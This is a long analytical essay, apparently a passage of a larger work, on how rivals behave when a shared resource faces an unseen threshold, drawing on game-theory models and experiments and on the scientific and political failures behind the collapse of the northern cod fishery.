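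### Taking from a pool of unknown size

In the 1990s, the psychologists David Budescu, Amnon Rapoport and Ramzi Suleiman studied experiments that resemble fishing more closely than buying chips to prevent a loss does. Each player asks for an amount from a shared pool without knowing exactly how much it holds, and if the requests add up to more than the pool, nobody gets anything.

*On the Provision of Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) summarises the main result, which is that the less certain people are about the size of the pool, the more they tend to overestimate it and the more they take. Possible explanations are that people mistake a wide range of possible sizes for a high average, that they are optimistic, and that their judgement is self-serving.

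However, players can take too much without misjudging anything. Suppose five self-interested players share a pool and get nothing if their requests exceed it. If the pool holds exactly 500, they can ask for 100 each and get it. If it is equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 1,000, the average is still 500, but each player's best request, given that the others reason the same way, is about 167. The requests then total 833, which the pool covers only one time in six, and each player can expect about 28. If the five acted as one, they would ask for 500 in total, succeed half the time and expect 50 each. A narrow range can instead reduce requests. If the pool held between 450 and 550, the five would ask for about 458 in total, less than they would take from a pool of exactly 500. In experiments with a very uncertain pool, misjudgment and self-interest both increase requests, so it is hard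 to say how much of the overharvesting comes from each.

### Repeated rounds and late warnings

The cod fleets fished the same stock for decades and could watch one another, while players of the chip game made a single decision. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, spread the decisions over ten rounds. They recruited 240 people at an Australian university to play in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each round. If the group's total contributions ended below the threshold, every player lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

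Groups that knew the threshold had, on average, a 90 per cent chance of averting the loss, compared with 42 per cent for groups that did not. Dannenberg and colleagues had earlier obtained about 100 and 42 per cent with the same design. Uncertainty therefore does harm in repeated games too, but it does not cause the near-total failure seen in the single-round game. Dannenberg and colleagues also found that uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know the odds of different thresholds, as is usual in a real fishery.

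The fall to 42 per cent makes rivalry look more harmful than it was. Players who did not know the threshold could be certain of safety only by giving everything they had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group acting as one would have given about $107 and accepted a 44 per cent chance of averting the loss. Real groups gave about $101, far more than the $11 that theory predicts for self-interested players. Most of the fall therefore came from the difficulty of the task rather than from free-riding. The Magdeburg result is better evidence for the pessimistic reading, because a group acting as one would have bought 200 chips there and the real groups bought about 80.

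Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a surprise warning after the fifth round. Telling groups that the threshold was between $84 and $156 did not help, and they had a 38 per cent chance of averting the loss. Groups told that it was between $108 and $132 clearly contributed more and had a 61 per cent chance, though with only ten groups of each kind, the difference in chances could be luck. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range contributed the $132 that would have made them safe. That would have cost each player $22, and the average player was already giving nearly $21.

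Uncertainty about timing has a different effect. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, ran a similar game with 246 people in groups of six who could not communicate. All of them knew the target, but some did not know when the game would end. Those players gave earlier, and in the groups that succeeded they tended to give more when others had just given more. Some gave much more than an equal share and others much less. When the game could end as early as the sixth round, fewer groups reached the target in time.

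### Where the argument is weakest

Most of these experiments used students playing for small sums, who could not lose their own money. The loss came once, at the end, so players could not watch a stock shrink and change course, as fishing nations can each year. The players were also equals, and the experimenters had told them truthfully that a threshold existed. An unknown threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

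The number of rivals also matters. In Barrett's model, a treaty among two or three countries can achieve full cooperation even without a threshold to deter them. The argument therefore fits the cod fishery of 1969, when eight countries each took more than 30,000 tonnes, better than it fits a contest between two or three leaders. Levhari and Mirman's result applies to two rivals, but in their main model the rivals deplete the stock by a third rather than destroy it.

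The argument also depends on the size of the loss, because in the formula for the widest range a larger loss offsets greater uncertainty. If players of the chip game had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the widest range would have been about 105 chips, and groups facing a threshold between 100 and 200 would have had only a coordination problem. A fishing fleet can limit its loss by switching to another stock, as the Spanish and Portuguese crews did when they turned from cod to turbot. AI developers would have no such alternative after a permanent loss of control, so under the same formula the larger loss could lead them to show restraint.

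## The case that an unseen threshold can restrain rivals

The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game started out in danger and had to pay to become safe. Many real rivals, by contrast, already use a resource at a level that has done no harm, and the danger lies in using more. If crossing the threshold would ruin everyone, including whoever crosses it, each rival has a selfish reason not to increase its use. It doesn't need a treaty or goodwill towards the others, and it doesn't need to know where the threshold is, because any increase might cross it.

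### A safe level with a hidden line above it

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017) models this situation with the example of a freshwater reservoir near the sea. Rain refills the reservoir every year, but if the users together draw too much in any year, salt water gets in and spoils it for good. The threshold never moves, but the geology is too complicated for anyone to locate it. The users know that their present total is safe because it has never let salt water in. Each year, every user takes an equal share of the safe amount and decides whether to take more.

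When users increase their total use, they learn only whether they have crossed the threshold. Suppose they raise the total from 50 to 60 and nothing happens. They now know that 60 is safe, but not whether the threshold is at 61 or 95. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon, which gives no sign of how close it is to bursting.

This kind of learning leads users to step up at most once. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100, and a single user wants to get from 50 to 70. Going straight there has a 60 per cent chance of success. Stopping at 60 first gives an 80 per cent chance of surviving the first step and a 75 per cent chance of surviving the second, which also comes to 60 per cent. Stopping delays the benefit without reducing the risk, so a user who is going to 70 should go at once. A user who stays at 50 learns nothing new and faces the same choice next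 year, so a step that is not worth taking now will not be worth taking later.

Whether to step at all depends on how much the user already has. A higher safe level means more to lose and less room to gain, so the best step shrinks as the safe level rises, and eventually it is zero. (Diekert cites Janis Joplin on having nothing left to lose.)

When several users share a resource, each keeps the immediate gain from its own extra use but bears only part of the added risk. Both effects encourage larger steps than a sole owner would take. A step that proves safe also shows everyone that a higher level of use is safe, but a selfish user gives no weight to this benefit to others. That encourages smaller steps, but usually not by enough to cancel the other two effects.

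Rivals can always end up in a worse outcome, in which they all grab everything immediately, because a user who expects the others to empty the reservoir saves nothing by holding back. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no user would gain by acting differently alone. If the safe amount is worth too little, it is the only equilibrium. Otherwise there is also a cautious equilibrium, which all the users prefer, in which they keep to the safe amount or increase their use once. In a case with ten fairly impatient users, Diekert calculates that caution is still the better choice over a wide range of safe levels, even for a user who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that all the others will grab everything.

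When the threshold is known, as when it is unknown, rivals either hold back or try to take everything. Diekert therefore argues that Barrett's sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds does not hold when the game continues over time. The existing level of use gives rivals something to agree on, much as a visible threshold would.

### A worked example

The following illustration simplifies the model. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100, and rivals currently share a safe total of 50 equally. Each decides once how much to take. If the total stays below the threshold, everyone gets what they took, and otherwise everyone gets nothing. For totals between 50 and 100:

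expected payoff = own use × (100 − total use) ÷ 50

A sole owner stays at 50 and gets 50. Going up to 60 would succeed 80 per cent of the time, so it would be worth only 48 on average, and larger steps are worse.

If two rivals each take 25, each gets 25. If one raises its take to 30 while the other stays at 25, the chance of ruin is 10 per cent, so the first can expect 27 and the other 22.5. Both therefore have a reason to take more, until each is taking about 33.3. At that point the risk of ruin is one in three and each can expect 22.2, less than the 25 each would have had if both had stayed where they were.

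| Rivals | Total use after the step | Chance of ruin | Expected payoff each | Payoff each if all stay at 50 | Safe total at which they would stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33% | 22.2 | 25 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 67% | 5.6 | 10 | 83.3 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 82% | 1.7 | 5 | 90.9 |

The last column is hopeful because it shows that two rivals would stay put without any agreement if safe use were already 67 or more. At a safe total of 70, for instance, each has 35. A rival that tried for 40 would face a one-in-six chance of losing everything, and its expected payoff would fall to 33.3. Five rivals would stay put only if the safe total were at least 83.3.

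### Who keeps the gain, and for how long

Restraint is harder to sustain in the worked example than in the original model, because each rival keeps its extra use for as long as the resource survives. In the original model's reservoir, a user who takes more water keeps the extra for only one year. After that, if any water is left, all the users share the new safe total equally.

Diekert solves one version in which extra use is worth less and less to a user who already has plenty, and the threshold could be anywhere from zero to the whole of the resource. Users stay put when the safe share of the resource is at least:

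((1 − β)N + β) ÷ ((1 − β)N + 3β)

N is the number of users, and β is again the weight they give to next year's benefits. The table shows the formula's results for two values of β.

| Users | Safe share needed if β = 0.8 | Safe share needed if β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 36% |
| 5 | 53% | 39% |
| 10 | 64% | 43% |

When users care a lot about the future, ten of them behave almost as cautiously as one, because a private gain that lasts a year is small compared with a permanent loss. This caution disappears when users are impatient. At a discount factor of β = 0.8, ten users whose safe level is below a fifth of the resource have no cautious equilibrium and empty it immediately.

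How much patience helps therefore depends a good deal on whether a rival can keep what it gains by moving first. If the others soon share in the gain, patience can offset the effect of having more rivals. In the worked example they never share in it, so more patience would not help.

### Where a fishery departs from the reservoir

Unlike the reservoir, a fish stock does not refill completely every year, so fleets can deplete it long before they reach any threshold, as Levhari and Mirman's two countries do. To study rivals who face both depletion and an unseen threshold, Diekert considers a mine that may cave in if its owners extract too much in one year. Fear of a cave-in can hold down extraction in the early years, which may leave the owners better off on average. But it cannot make them spread extraction over time as a single owner would, and once their yearly extraction falls below the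 level they know to be safe, they resume the usual race to extract.

Crossing the threshold may also do its damage only after some years. In that case, users still have no reason to split one increase into several smaller ones, but increasing their use becomes more attractive because they enjoy the gains before the loss arrives.

Some users cannot jump straight to their preferred level of use, because they lack the equipment or because the resource is still growing. They approach it in stages and end up at a more cautious level. This result assumes they trust one another to stop. Diekert expects that real users would often try to grab first, because they would see the temptation to do so increase every year.

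The assumption that rivals know their present use is safe is the hardest to apply to fishing, because a constant catch can become dangerous as the stock shrinks, even if nobody increases it. In the late 1980s, boats were catching about as much northern cod a year as they had on average in the century before 1950, so a long record seemed to show that this amount was safe. But the earlier crews had taken it from a much larger stock, and the smaller one could not sustain it.

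Diekert concedes that few real resources follow the model's pattern, in which users raise their use once, and then either the increases stop or the resource collapses. The model is useful because it isolates one motive that the pessimistic argument tends to leave out.

### Other models of caution

Economists have mostly studied the case of a single owner. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011) asked how an owner should respond to the risk of a regime shift, an abrupt and lasting change in how an ecosystem works. If only outside forces could cause the shift and it would destroy the stock, the owner should fish harder, because any fish left in the sea may be lost anyway. If heavier fishing makes the shift more likely, and the shift would leave the stock alive but less productive, the owner should fish less. A threshold therefore encourages caution only in people who believe their own restraint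 affects the outcome.

Models with rivals give this idea some support. According to Diekert, Sakamoto (2014) found that competing users can also become more careful when the danger depends on harvesting. Miller and Nkuiya (2016) added a possible regime shift to Levhari and Mirman's fish war model and let countries form coalitions. When the danger depended on how much the countries fished, larger coalitions formed, and in some cases every country joined.

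Bochet and colleagues (2013) got a less encouraging result in the laboratory. Like Diekert's game, theirs had both a cautious and a dangerous equilibrium, but the participants failed to settle on the cautious one. Diekert points out that it is unclear whether the participants could talk to each other.

### Experiments in which a threshold helped

An experiment at Stockholm University tested whether a threshold changes how people harvest a shared stock. It had 150 participants, mostly in groups of four, who could talk whenever they liked but chose in private. The stock began at 50 units. For 20 of the groups, regrowth dropped from 7 units a round to 1 if the stock fell below 20, and stayed there until the stock recovered to 25. The other 21 groups had no such threshold.

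The groups with a threshold overharvested less and earned more. Groups that made agreements and kept them achieved about 86 per cent of the highest possible earnings with a threshold and only 66 to 69 per cent without one, although theory predicted that they would do equally well under both conditions. The danger seems to have made their discussions more effective. But the players knew exactly where the threshold was, so the result doesn't show that an unseen threshold would have the same effect.

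Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015), in *Collective action and the risk of ecosystem regime shifts*, varied the probability that a threshold existed, setting it at 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent. The probability made no clear difference to whether groups crossed the threshold. Groups were more inclined to agree on a plan at the outset when the threshold was certain or very likely, and groups that agreed early were more likely to avoid crossing it.

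A later version of the game went to people who fish for a living. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, describe sessions with 256 small-scale fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. They played in 64 groups of four and earned 500 pesos, about 14 US cents, for each fish they caught. The stock started at 50 fish, and the players could talk. After six ordinary rounds, the researchers restored the stock and assigned 16 groups to each of four conditions for ten more rounds:

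- Nothing changed.
- A climate event had created a threshold at 28 fish, below which the stock would grow by only 1 fish a round.
- Such an event had a 50 per cent chance of happening in each round.
- It had some chance between 10 and 90 per cent of happening in each round, and nobody knew the exact figure.

In *Uncertainty can help protect local commons in the face of climate change*, Schill and Rocha (2019) report a median stock of 27 fish with no threshold, about 29 with a threshold that was certain, and 31 in each of the two uncertain conditions. The difference from the no-threshold condition approached statistical significance only for groups that did not know the odds (p = 0.08). None of those groups emptied the fishery, while five of the 16 groups without a threshold did. After adjusting for community and for how groups had played earlier, Schill and Rocha estimate that not knowing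 the odds added between seven and eight fish to the median stock.

Results also varied widely by community. About 90 per cent of the groups that faced a possible threshold crossed it in one community, compared with 25 per cent in another. The estimated effect of belonging to the worst-performing community was larger than the benefit of uncertainty about the threshold.

Rocha and colleagues find that individual fishers took less in all three threshold conditions, and that the 50 per cent risk reduced catches the most. They also measured cooperation by comparing each fisher's catch with an equal share of the fish the group could safely take. None of the conditions changed this measure significantly, so they conclude that cooperation did not break down.

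These results are the best experimental support for restraint among people who depend on a shared resource, but they concern a different kind of ignorance from that in Diekert's model. The fishers knew that the threshold would be at 28 but not whether it existed yet. Because the researchers drew again every round and the change was permanent, the threshold had about a 97 per cent chance of appearing within five rounds in the 50 per cent condition.

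### Experiments in which the location was unknown

When the threshold's location is uncertain, the evidence looks more like Barrett and Dannenberg's. In *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty*, Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter (2022) had 318 American students claim tokens from a shared pool in groups of six. The payoff rule was the same as in the worked example, so everyone got nothing if the group's claims exceeded the threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was 100. Others knew it was 50, 100 or 150, and some of these also knew the three values were equally likely. In some rounds, players could exchange text messages for 90 seconds before deciding.

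| What players knew | Rounds over the threshold, no messages | Rounds over the threshold, with messages | Average claim, no messages | Average claim, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold is 100 | 23% | 5% | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| 50, 100 or 150, equally likely | 62% | 45% | 19.5 | 17.0 |
| 50, 100 or 150, odds unknown | 55% | 36% | 18.2 | 15.3 |

Uncertainty made collapse more common, though part of the increase was unavoidable. With three equally likely thresholds, a group trying to earn as much as possible on average would claim 100 in total, or about 17 each, and would still overshoot a third of the time. Self-interested players who were indifferent to risk would claim 25 each and overshoot two-thirds of the time. Groups that could not communicate overshot nearly that often. Groups that could communicate claimed 17.0 each on average, almost exactly the best amount. But their claims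 varied from round to round, so they earned 8.9 tokens each instead of the 11.1 that a perfectly coordinated group could expect.

This does not refute Diekert. The only total certain to be safe was 50, a third of the highest possible threshold. That is much too little to restrain six rivals, so both arguments predict that restraint would fail. A better test would give a few players a valuable amount they knew to be safe and see whether they stayed within it.

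Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, ran a harvesting game with 90 groups of four. Groups that learned a range for the threshold cooperated about as well as groups that learned only that one existed, so a rough estimate may not add much. Knowing that a threshold exists may therefore do some good even when nobody can say roughly where it is, but this does not show that people will stop in time.

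### What decides between restraint and ruin

Whether rivals hold back depends on both their number and the value of the status quo. Under the rule in the worked example, eight equal rivals, the number of main cod-fishing countries in 1969, would hold back only if the total they knew to be safe was already 89 per cent of the highest level at which the threshold could lie. Two rivals would need 67 per cent. The real fishery was more complicated, but a large group needs a much more valuable safe position than a small one to hold back.

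For the threshold to restrain rivals, ruin also has to be close to total. If crossing the threshold in the worked example left each rival with a quarter of what it was taking, perhaps because it could send its boats elsewhere, a sole owner would take a small gamble, raising use from 50 to 58. Two rivals would raise it to about 78, and their chance of ruin would rise from 33 to 56 per cent. If the damage is worse the further users overshoot, a sole owner has a reason to advance in smaller steps. Diekert's calculations suggest that two rivals would still make their whole increase at once unless they were extraordinarily patient.

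Seeing each other's moves can make it easier or harder for rivals to hold back. Users who can see what happened last year could agree on the step that a sole owner would take, and threaten to use up the resource if anyone goes further. Diekert thinks this might be enough to produce the best outcome, though it is doubtful that they would carry out the threat. In Colombia, by contrast, some concealment may have helped. The players saw only the size of the stock, and Schill and Rocha suggest that when it fell unexpectedly, they could blame the climate and keep trusting one another.

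That kind of trust helps people who already want to cooperate, but it does nothing to stop a rival who means to take more. The reservoir's users also know how much they are drawing in total. Off Newfoundland before 1977, catch reports were so incomplete that a country that wanted to stay at a safe level could not tell whether the fleets' combined catch was still within it.

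## The case that the danger was visible and was discounted

After 1977 one government could set the catch for nearly all of the northern cod. The third reading of the collapse holds that evidence of overfishing existed, and that this government's officials first misread it and then overrode it. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), an advocacy work, argues bluntly that politicians who wanted to keep voters in work subsidised the industry's expansion and set catches above the recommended levels.

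This describes 1989 to 1992 fairly well, but not the years before. Until 1988 ministers mostly set the total allowable catch (TAC) that their scientists' figures supported, and the figures were wrong.

### How catch rates can hide a decline

Scientists cannot count cod directly, so they track a measure that should rise and fall with the number of fish. The cheapest is the catch rate, or catch per unit effort, which is how much fish a boat takes per hour or day of fishing. If crews fished in random places, the catch rate would fall along with the stock. But trawler crews went where the cod gathered to spawn, and as the stock shrank they kept finding the places where the remaining fish had gathered. Rose and Kulka (1999) called this hyperaggregation and argued that it let the catch rate rise while northern cod declined.

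A simple equation describes the problem:

catch rate = qN^b

N is the number of fish, q is how effective the boats are, and b is how closely the catch rate follows the number of fish. If b is 1, halving the stock halves the catch rate. If b is 0, the catch rate stays the same whatever the size of the stock. The table uses a b of 0.3 as an illustration, not as an estimate for northern cod. Both the stock and the catch rate start at 100. The last column shows what happens if scientists assume b is 1 and officials then set a TAC meant to remove 18 per cent of the stock.

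| Fish left | Catch rate | Share of the stock that the TAC really removes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 18% |
| 80 | 94 | 21% |
| 50 | 81 | 29% |
| 20 | 62 | 56% |
| 10 | 50 | 90% |

When 80 per cent of the fish have gone, the catch rate has fallen by only about 38 per cent. Scientists who judged the stock by the catch rate would believe it was three times its real size, an error that grows as the stock shrinks. Officials who thought they were being careful would then let boats take more than half of the remaining fish in a year.

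Better boats and gear make this worse by raising q. If crews in this example also became about 5 per cent more effective every year, the catch rate would be the same after a decade as at the start, even though four-fifths of the fish were gone.

In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1991), three of the government's own scientists, Baird, Bishop and Murphy, reviewed what had gone wrong. The catch rate for northern cod had more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. They concluded that part of this increase came from changes in the fleet's efficiency, so later assessments left out the catch rates from 1978 to 1982.

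The role of catch rates in the collapse is less certain than many accounts suggest. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, re-estimated the stock from research surveys alone and compared the results. Using catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size (b in the equation) was a significant factor in the collapse. The table shows how such an error can grow, but it may exaggerate what happened off Newfoundland.

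### Two measures that did not agree

The government also ran research surveys, in which a vessel tows a standard net across the whole area, including places with few fish. Survey catches should therefore fall when the stock shrinks into a few dense groups. But the Canadian series began only in 1978, so a single odd year could sway the results. Unusually cold water could also move fish out of the net's reach. One hypothesis in a later Fisheries and Oceans Canada paper is that the surveys, too, failed to detect a steady decline after the mid-1980s.

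Scientists estimated the stock by working backwards from the catch. For the cod born in a given year, they added up the number caught and an allowance for natural deaths to work out how many had been alive at each age. This works well for fish born long ago but badly for young ones, because most of those are still in the sea. For the most recent years, which matter most for the next TAC, scientists had to choose the level of fishing mortality that best matched the catch rate or the survey.

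Baird and colleagues write that the survey always indicated a smaller stock than the catch rate did, that the assessment usually settled about midway between them, and that nothing justified giving either one more weight. If the survey was right, the midpoint kept half of the catch rate's error. The statistical tests for choosing a value also conflicted, so scientists had to rely on their judgement, and they did not always apply the same criteria from year to year.

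### The warnings of 1986

Inshore fishermen's own catches were a third source of evidence. When these fell in the mid-1980s, the fishermen blamed the offshore trawlers. A group of scientists who studied the poor 1985 season blamed cold water instead.

The Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association then paid for an independent review by biologists at Memorial University, who finished it in four weeks. They concluded that the fisheries department had consistently underestimated fishing mortality and that there were fewer cod than it believed. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, 1997) reports that the department dismissed the review as superficial and biased towards the fishermen who had sponsored it. A scientist who later chaired the department's advisory committee recalled the analysis as "somewhat naive" and easy to discount.

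George Winters, a scientist who ran a division of the department's Newfoundland office, was saying much the same thing in private. In a short paper for a meeting in November 1986, he argued that the department had overestimated the stock since 1977 because it relied too much on trawler catch rates. He also attacked its habit of taking the midpoint between its two measures of the stock. Both measures might be biased in the same direction, he wrote, or only one might be, in which case scientists should discard that one unless they could work out the size of the bias. He found that inshore catches fell when the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock, which supported the fishermen's explanation over the one that blamed cold water.

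The meeting was held by the Canadian Atlantic Fisheries Scientific Advisory Committee (CAFSAC), the government scientists who advised on catches. Its revised figures implied that the right catches since 1977 had been 30 to 70 per cent lower than scientists had advised. But the committee said this much uncertainty was not unusual for a cod stock, and it repeated the existing estimates of how much the stock had grown. While criticising the review, the department never said publicly that its own committee agreed with the review's main point.

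Then the 1986 autumn survey found far more cod than any earlier one. Hutchings and colleagues point out that the stock could not have grown that much in one year and argue that scientists should have been suspicious of the figure. Baird and colleagues explain why it seemed believable at the time. In 1984 and 1985, the water near the bottom had been the coldest since the surveys began, and survey catches of some flatfish, which few boats fished for, had also dropped. The low cod figures for those two years therefore looked faulty, and the high 1986 figure looked like a return to normal.

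With that survey included, the 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes, counting fish aged four and over, and fishing mortality at 0.21, almost exactly on target. Later work estimated the 1986 stock at about 60 per cent of what the 1987 assessment had shown. An outside review in 1987, led by the American scientist Lee Alverson, found that the data fit a twofold range of fishing mortality.

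The department had the correct objection from 1986, but the official advice was wrong until 1988. Harris and his panel blamed the scientists' "emotional and intellectual commitment" to the belief that their strategy was working. The panel thought that without this commitment, the scientists might have rechecked the weak parts of the assessment in response to the inshore fishermen's complaints. However, the inshore evidence was also unclear. Inshore catches had returned to their 1982 level by 1990, but by then crews were using more gear and working farther from shore.

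### The 1989 revision and the Harris panel

In autumn 1988 the scientists assessed the stock with a new method, ADAPT, which relied less on their judgement. The catch rate had continued to slip, and the 1986 survey now looked like an outlier. A second assessment early in 1989, with all the data for 1988, confirmed the result. At the target fishing rate, the catch for 1989 should be 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's total allowable catch (TAC). The stock had also stopped growing, because the groups of cod born in 1983 and 1984 were among the smallest in 28 years of records.

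On 8 February 1989 the fisheries minister set a provisional TAC of 235,000 tonnes. According to Emery, the aim was to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". The second aim had some scientific support, since Baird and colleagues report that this catch was expected to leave the stock about as large at the start of 1990 as it had been a year earlier. On the figures he had, the minister was giving up growth in the stock rather than knowingly depleting it.

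Four days later he set up the Harris panel. It heard 78 presentations, most of them from inshore fishermen, who described putting more boats and gear in the water for fewer fish. Many said they had warned the department and nobody had listened. The fishermen wanted scientists to use inshore catch records in the assessments, and the panel later recommended this.

In its final report, in February 1990, the panel backed the new assessment after checking it with several other methods. It put fishing mortality at 0.45 or higher and urged the government to cut it immediately to 0.30 or less and then, as soon as feasible, to 0.20. Reaching 0.20 would roughly halve the share of the stock that boats took each year. The panel warned that even at 0.30, recovery would probably be very slow, and an ordinary year of poor ocean conditions could reverse it.

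The same report said that there was no immediate threat to the stock's survival. It predicted that recent catches, if they continued, would cause a significant and possibly very serious decline, but it did not call for a closure. A minister could have used it to justify either acting quickly or waiting.

### Advice and decisions, 1988 to 1992

The table sets the advice for each year beside the TAC, in tonnes. The "target rate" is a fishing mortality of about 0.20.

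| Year | Scientific advice | TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 266,000 to 290,000 at the target rate | 266,000 |
| 1989 | 125,000 at the target rate | 235,000 |
| 1990 | Harris panel: cut fishing mortality from at least 0.45 to 0.30 or less | 199,000 |
| 1991 | 100,000 at the target rate; 150,000 and 170,000 as other options | 190,000 |
| 1992 | 50,000 at the target rate (advice of June 1992) | 185,000, cut to 120,000 in February |

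(Baird and colleagues give both figures for 1988.)

When the minister released the Harris report in March 1990, he accepted its "basic principles" but refused to lower that year's TAC any further, citing "the additional hardships it would produce in 1990" (quoted in Emery). The government added that it had already cut the TAC by 25 per cent since 1988 and would base future limits on scientific assessments and talks with the industry, allowing for the social and economic effects.

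The 1991 figures need careful interpretation because scientists themselves softened the advice. Hutchings and colleagues explain that CAFSAC offered three options. The lowest, 100,000 tonnes, matched the target fishing mortality. The highest, 170,000 tonnes, matched a fishing mortality of 0.40, twice the target. The middle option came from the "50 per cent rule", under which officials moved the TAC only halfway from its current level to the target. Officials had adopted the rule in 1988 because the industry found sudden large changes disruptive.

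CAFSAC also advised that fishing did not need to come down to the target rate in 1991. The committee of industry and government representatives that next considered the advice therefore ignored the lowest option and discussed 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 tonnes. The minister chose 190,000, which was above the figure for twice the target rate and higher than any of the scientists' options, but the scientists had already told him that the most cautious option was unnecessary.

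The 1989 decision is harder to defend on these terms. The gradual rule would have allowed a TAC of about 196,000 tonnes, halfway between the old TAC of 266,000 and the 125,000 at the target rate. The actual TAC of 235,000 was well above even that. The rule also works poorly when a stock is falling, because officials close only half the gap each year while the target keeps dropping.

By February 1992 the minister was John Crosbie, a Newfoundlander. That month he cut the quota by less than a Canadian scientific panel had called for the week before, and he left the traditional inshore fishery without catch limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Canada Slashes Cod Quota in Fishing Crisis* quotes his reason for hope, "We have been in this area before, and the fishery has recovered." Baird and colleagues do estimate that the stock grew about two and a half times between the mid-1970s and 1984. But that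 recovery had depended on good numbers of young fish, and the groups born in 1983 and 1984 were small.

By a rough estimate, ministers' choices let boats catch at least 178,000 tonnes more in 1989 and 1991 combined than the target rate allowed. That is more than the whole spawning stock weighed by mid-1992, so the gap between advice and decision was large compared with what was left. This does not show that following the advice would have saved the stock, because many of the extra fish would have died of other causes by then or were too young to spawn.

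### Why cuts had become so costly

Overestimating a stock can do harm in two ways. If this year's estimate is too high, the total allowable catch (TAC) will be too high as well, but officials can correct that the next year. An overly high forecast leads people to buy boats and build plants, and the boats, plants and debts remain after scientists correct the forecast.

An industry built to handle the 400,000 tonnes that the 1982 task force forecast would have had a third of its capacity idle at the TAC of the mid-1980s, and more than two-thirds idle at the 125,000 tonnes advised in 1989. Probably few firms built for exactly that forecast, but the comparison shows roughly what the 1989 advice meant to anyone who had believed the forecast.

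Harris described how the pressure built up. Licence holders expect enough fish to live on, plant owners expect enough to make a profit, and boat owners need larger landings to repay their loans. Officials find it hard to refuse the licences and loans, and later to refuse the catches that people then depend on. The panel also saw that investment in better equipment could mislead the scientists. If they count a day's fishing by a modern boat as equal to a day by an old one, they underestimate the effort behind the catch and overestimate the stock, which seems to justify a higher TAC and more investment.

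Jobs had long carried great weight in these decisions. The 1982 task force proposed that the government put the industry's financial health first and employment second, and said most people who knew the fishery thought the government had until then ranked employment at least as high as financial health. As the TAC fell, the government announced $130 million in 1989 to help workers and communities affected by plant closures, and a five-year, $584 million aid programme in May 1990.

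Halving the TAC in 1989 would have closed plants that year in return for a larger stock some years later. The minister would also have had to rely on scientists who had just admitted to more than a decade of error, which may have made it easier to hope that they were wrong again. In hindsight, keeping the plants open at the stock's expense was a poor choice. Hakai Magazine's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* describes modelling that suggests strict management after the foreign trawlers left could have supported catches of about 200,000 tonnes a year indefinitely.

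### How uncertainty reached ministers

Hutchings and colleagues partly blame the way the department passed science upwards. Scientists debated working papers among themselves. A subcommittee wrote a report, which the public could not see, and a steering committee turned it into advice for industry representatives and managers. Each stage simplified the one before, and the final advice often gave a single account of the stock's health, with no margin of error and no sign that some scientists disagreed. The options for 1991 came with little information on how likely the stock was to grow or shrink under each.

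Finlayson, who published a book on the assessments in 1994, interviewed scientists and other staff at the department. He argues that social processes inside and around the institution shaped its picture of the stock, and that in many respects this explains the assessments better than the scientists' own accounts do. The midpoint between the two measures fits this view, because it had no statistical basis but people who trusted different data could agree on it.

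Hutchings and colleagues also accuse the department of interference. They say it denied survey data to scientists who did not normally take part in the annual assessments and forbade staff to discuss politically sensitive stocks in public. In 1995 it reprimanded a scientist who had told a newspaper that overfishing alone had destroyed the cod. They criticize the system, not individuals, and propose an independent research body.

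William Doubleday, the head of the department's science directorate, gave its reply in testimony recorded in the House of Commons' *FISH Committee Meeting* (1997). He said that the paper quoted documents selectively, sometimes using only part of a sentence. He also said that he had chaired CAFSAC for part of the 1980s and that nobody had ever asked him to change data or advice. He answered the complaint about missing risk estimates by saying that nobody in the United States or Europe was publishing them then either, and compared it to blaming carmakers for not building minivans in the 1960s. He said he could find only one reprimand in the files, the one from 1995, and that 10 of the 14 papers Hutchings and colleagues cited in the scientist's defence had appeared at least a year after it.

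The Canadian Association of University Teachers, which took the biologists' side, reports in *battle over fisheries policy* that the deputy minister accused the journal of printing "tabloid journalism". Doubleday and another senior official sued Ransom Myers, a former department scientist who had told a newspaper that the department suppressed papers whose conclusions it disliked. Thirty-six scientists signed a letter supporting the critics. The department sent its staff a memo telling them not to discuss the matter with the media.

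The reprimand and several of the disputed documents date from 1995, so they bear on how the department explained the collapse rather than why it happened. The events of 1986 are stronger evidence. Doubleday is right that formal risk analysis came later, but the department did not need it to tell ministers and the public that its own committee thought past catches had been far too high. The advice for 1991 points to a different failure, because the scientists' committee, rather than a politician, took the lowest catch out of the discussion.

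### What nobody predicted

Doubleday also told the House of Commons committee that every forecast of the collapse he had seen was made after it happened. He said that scientists in the 1980s, himself included, thought cod were so robust that fleets could overfish them to some extent without real danger, since no cod stock had collapsed in living memory. He noted that the Harris panel had expected the stock to recover gradually with the fishery still open.

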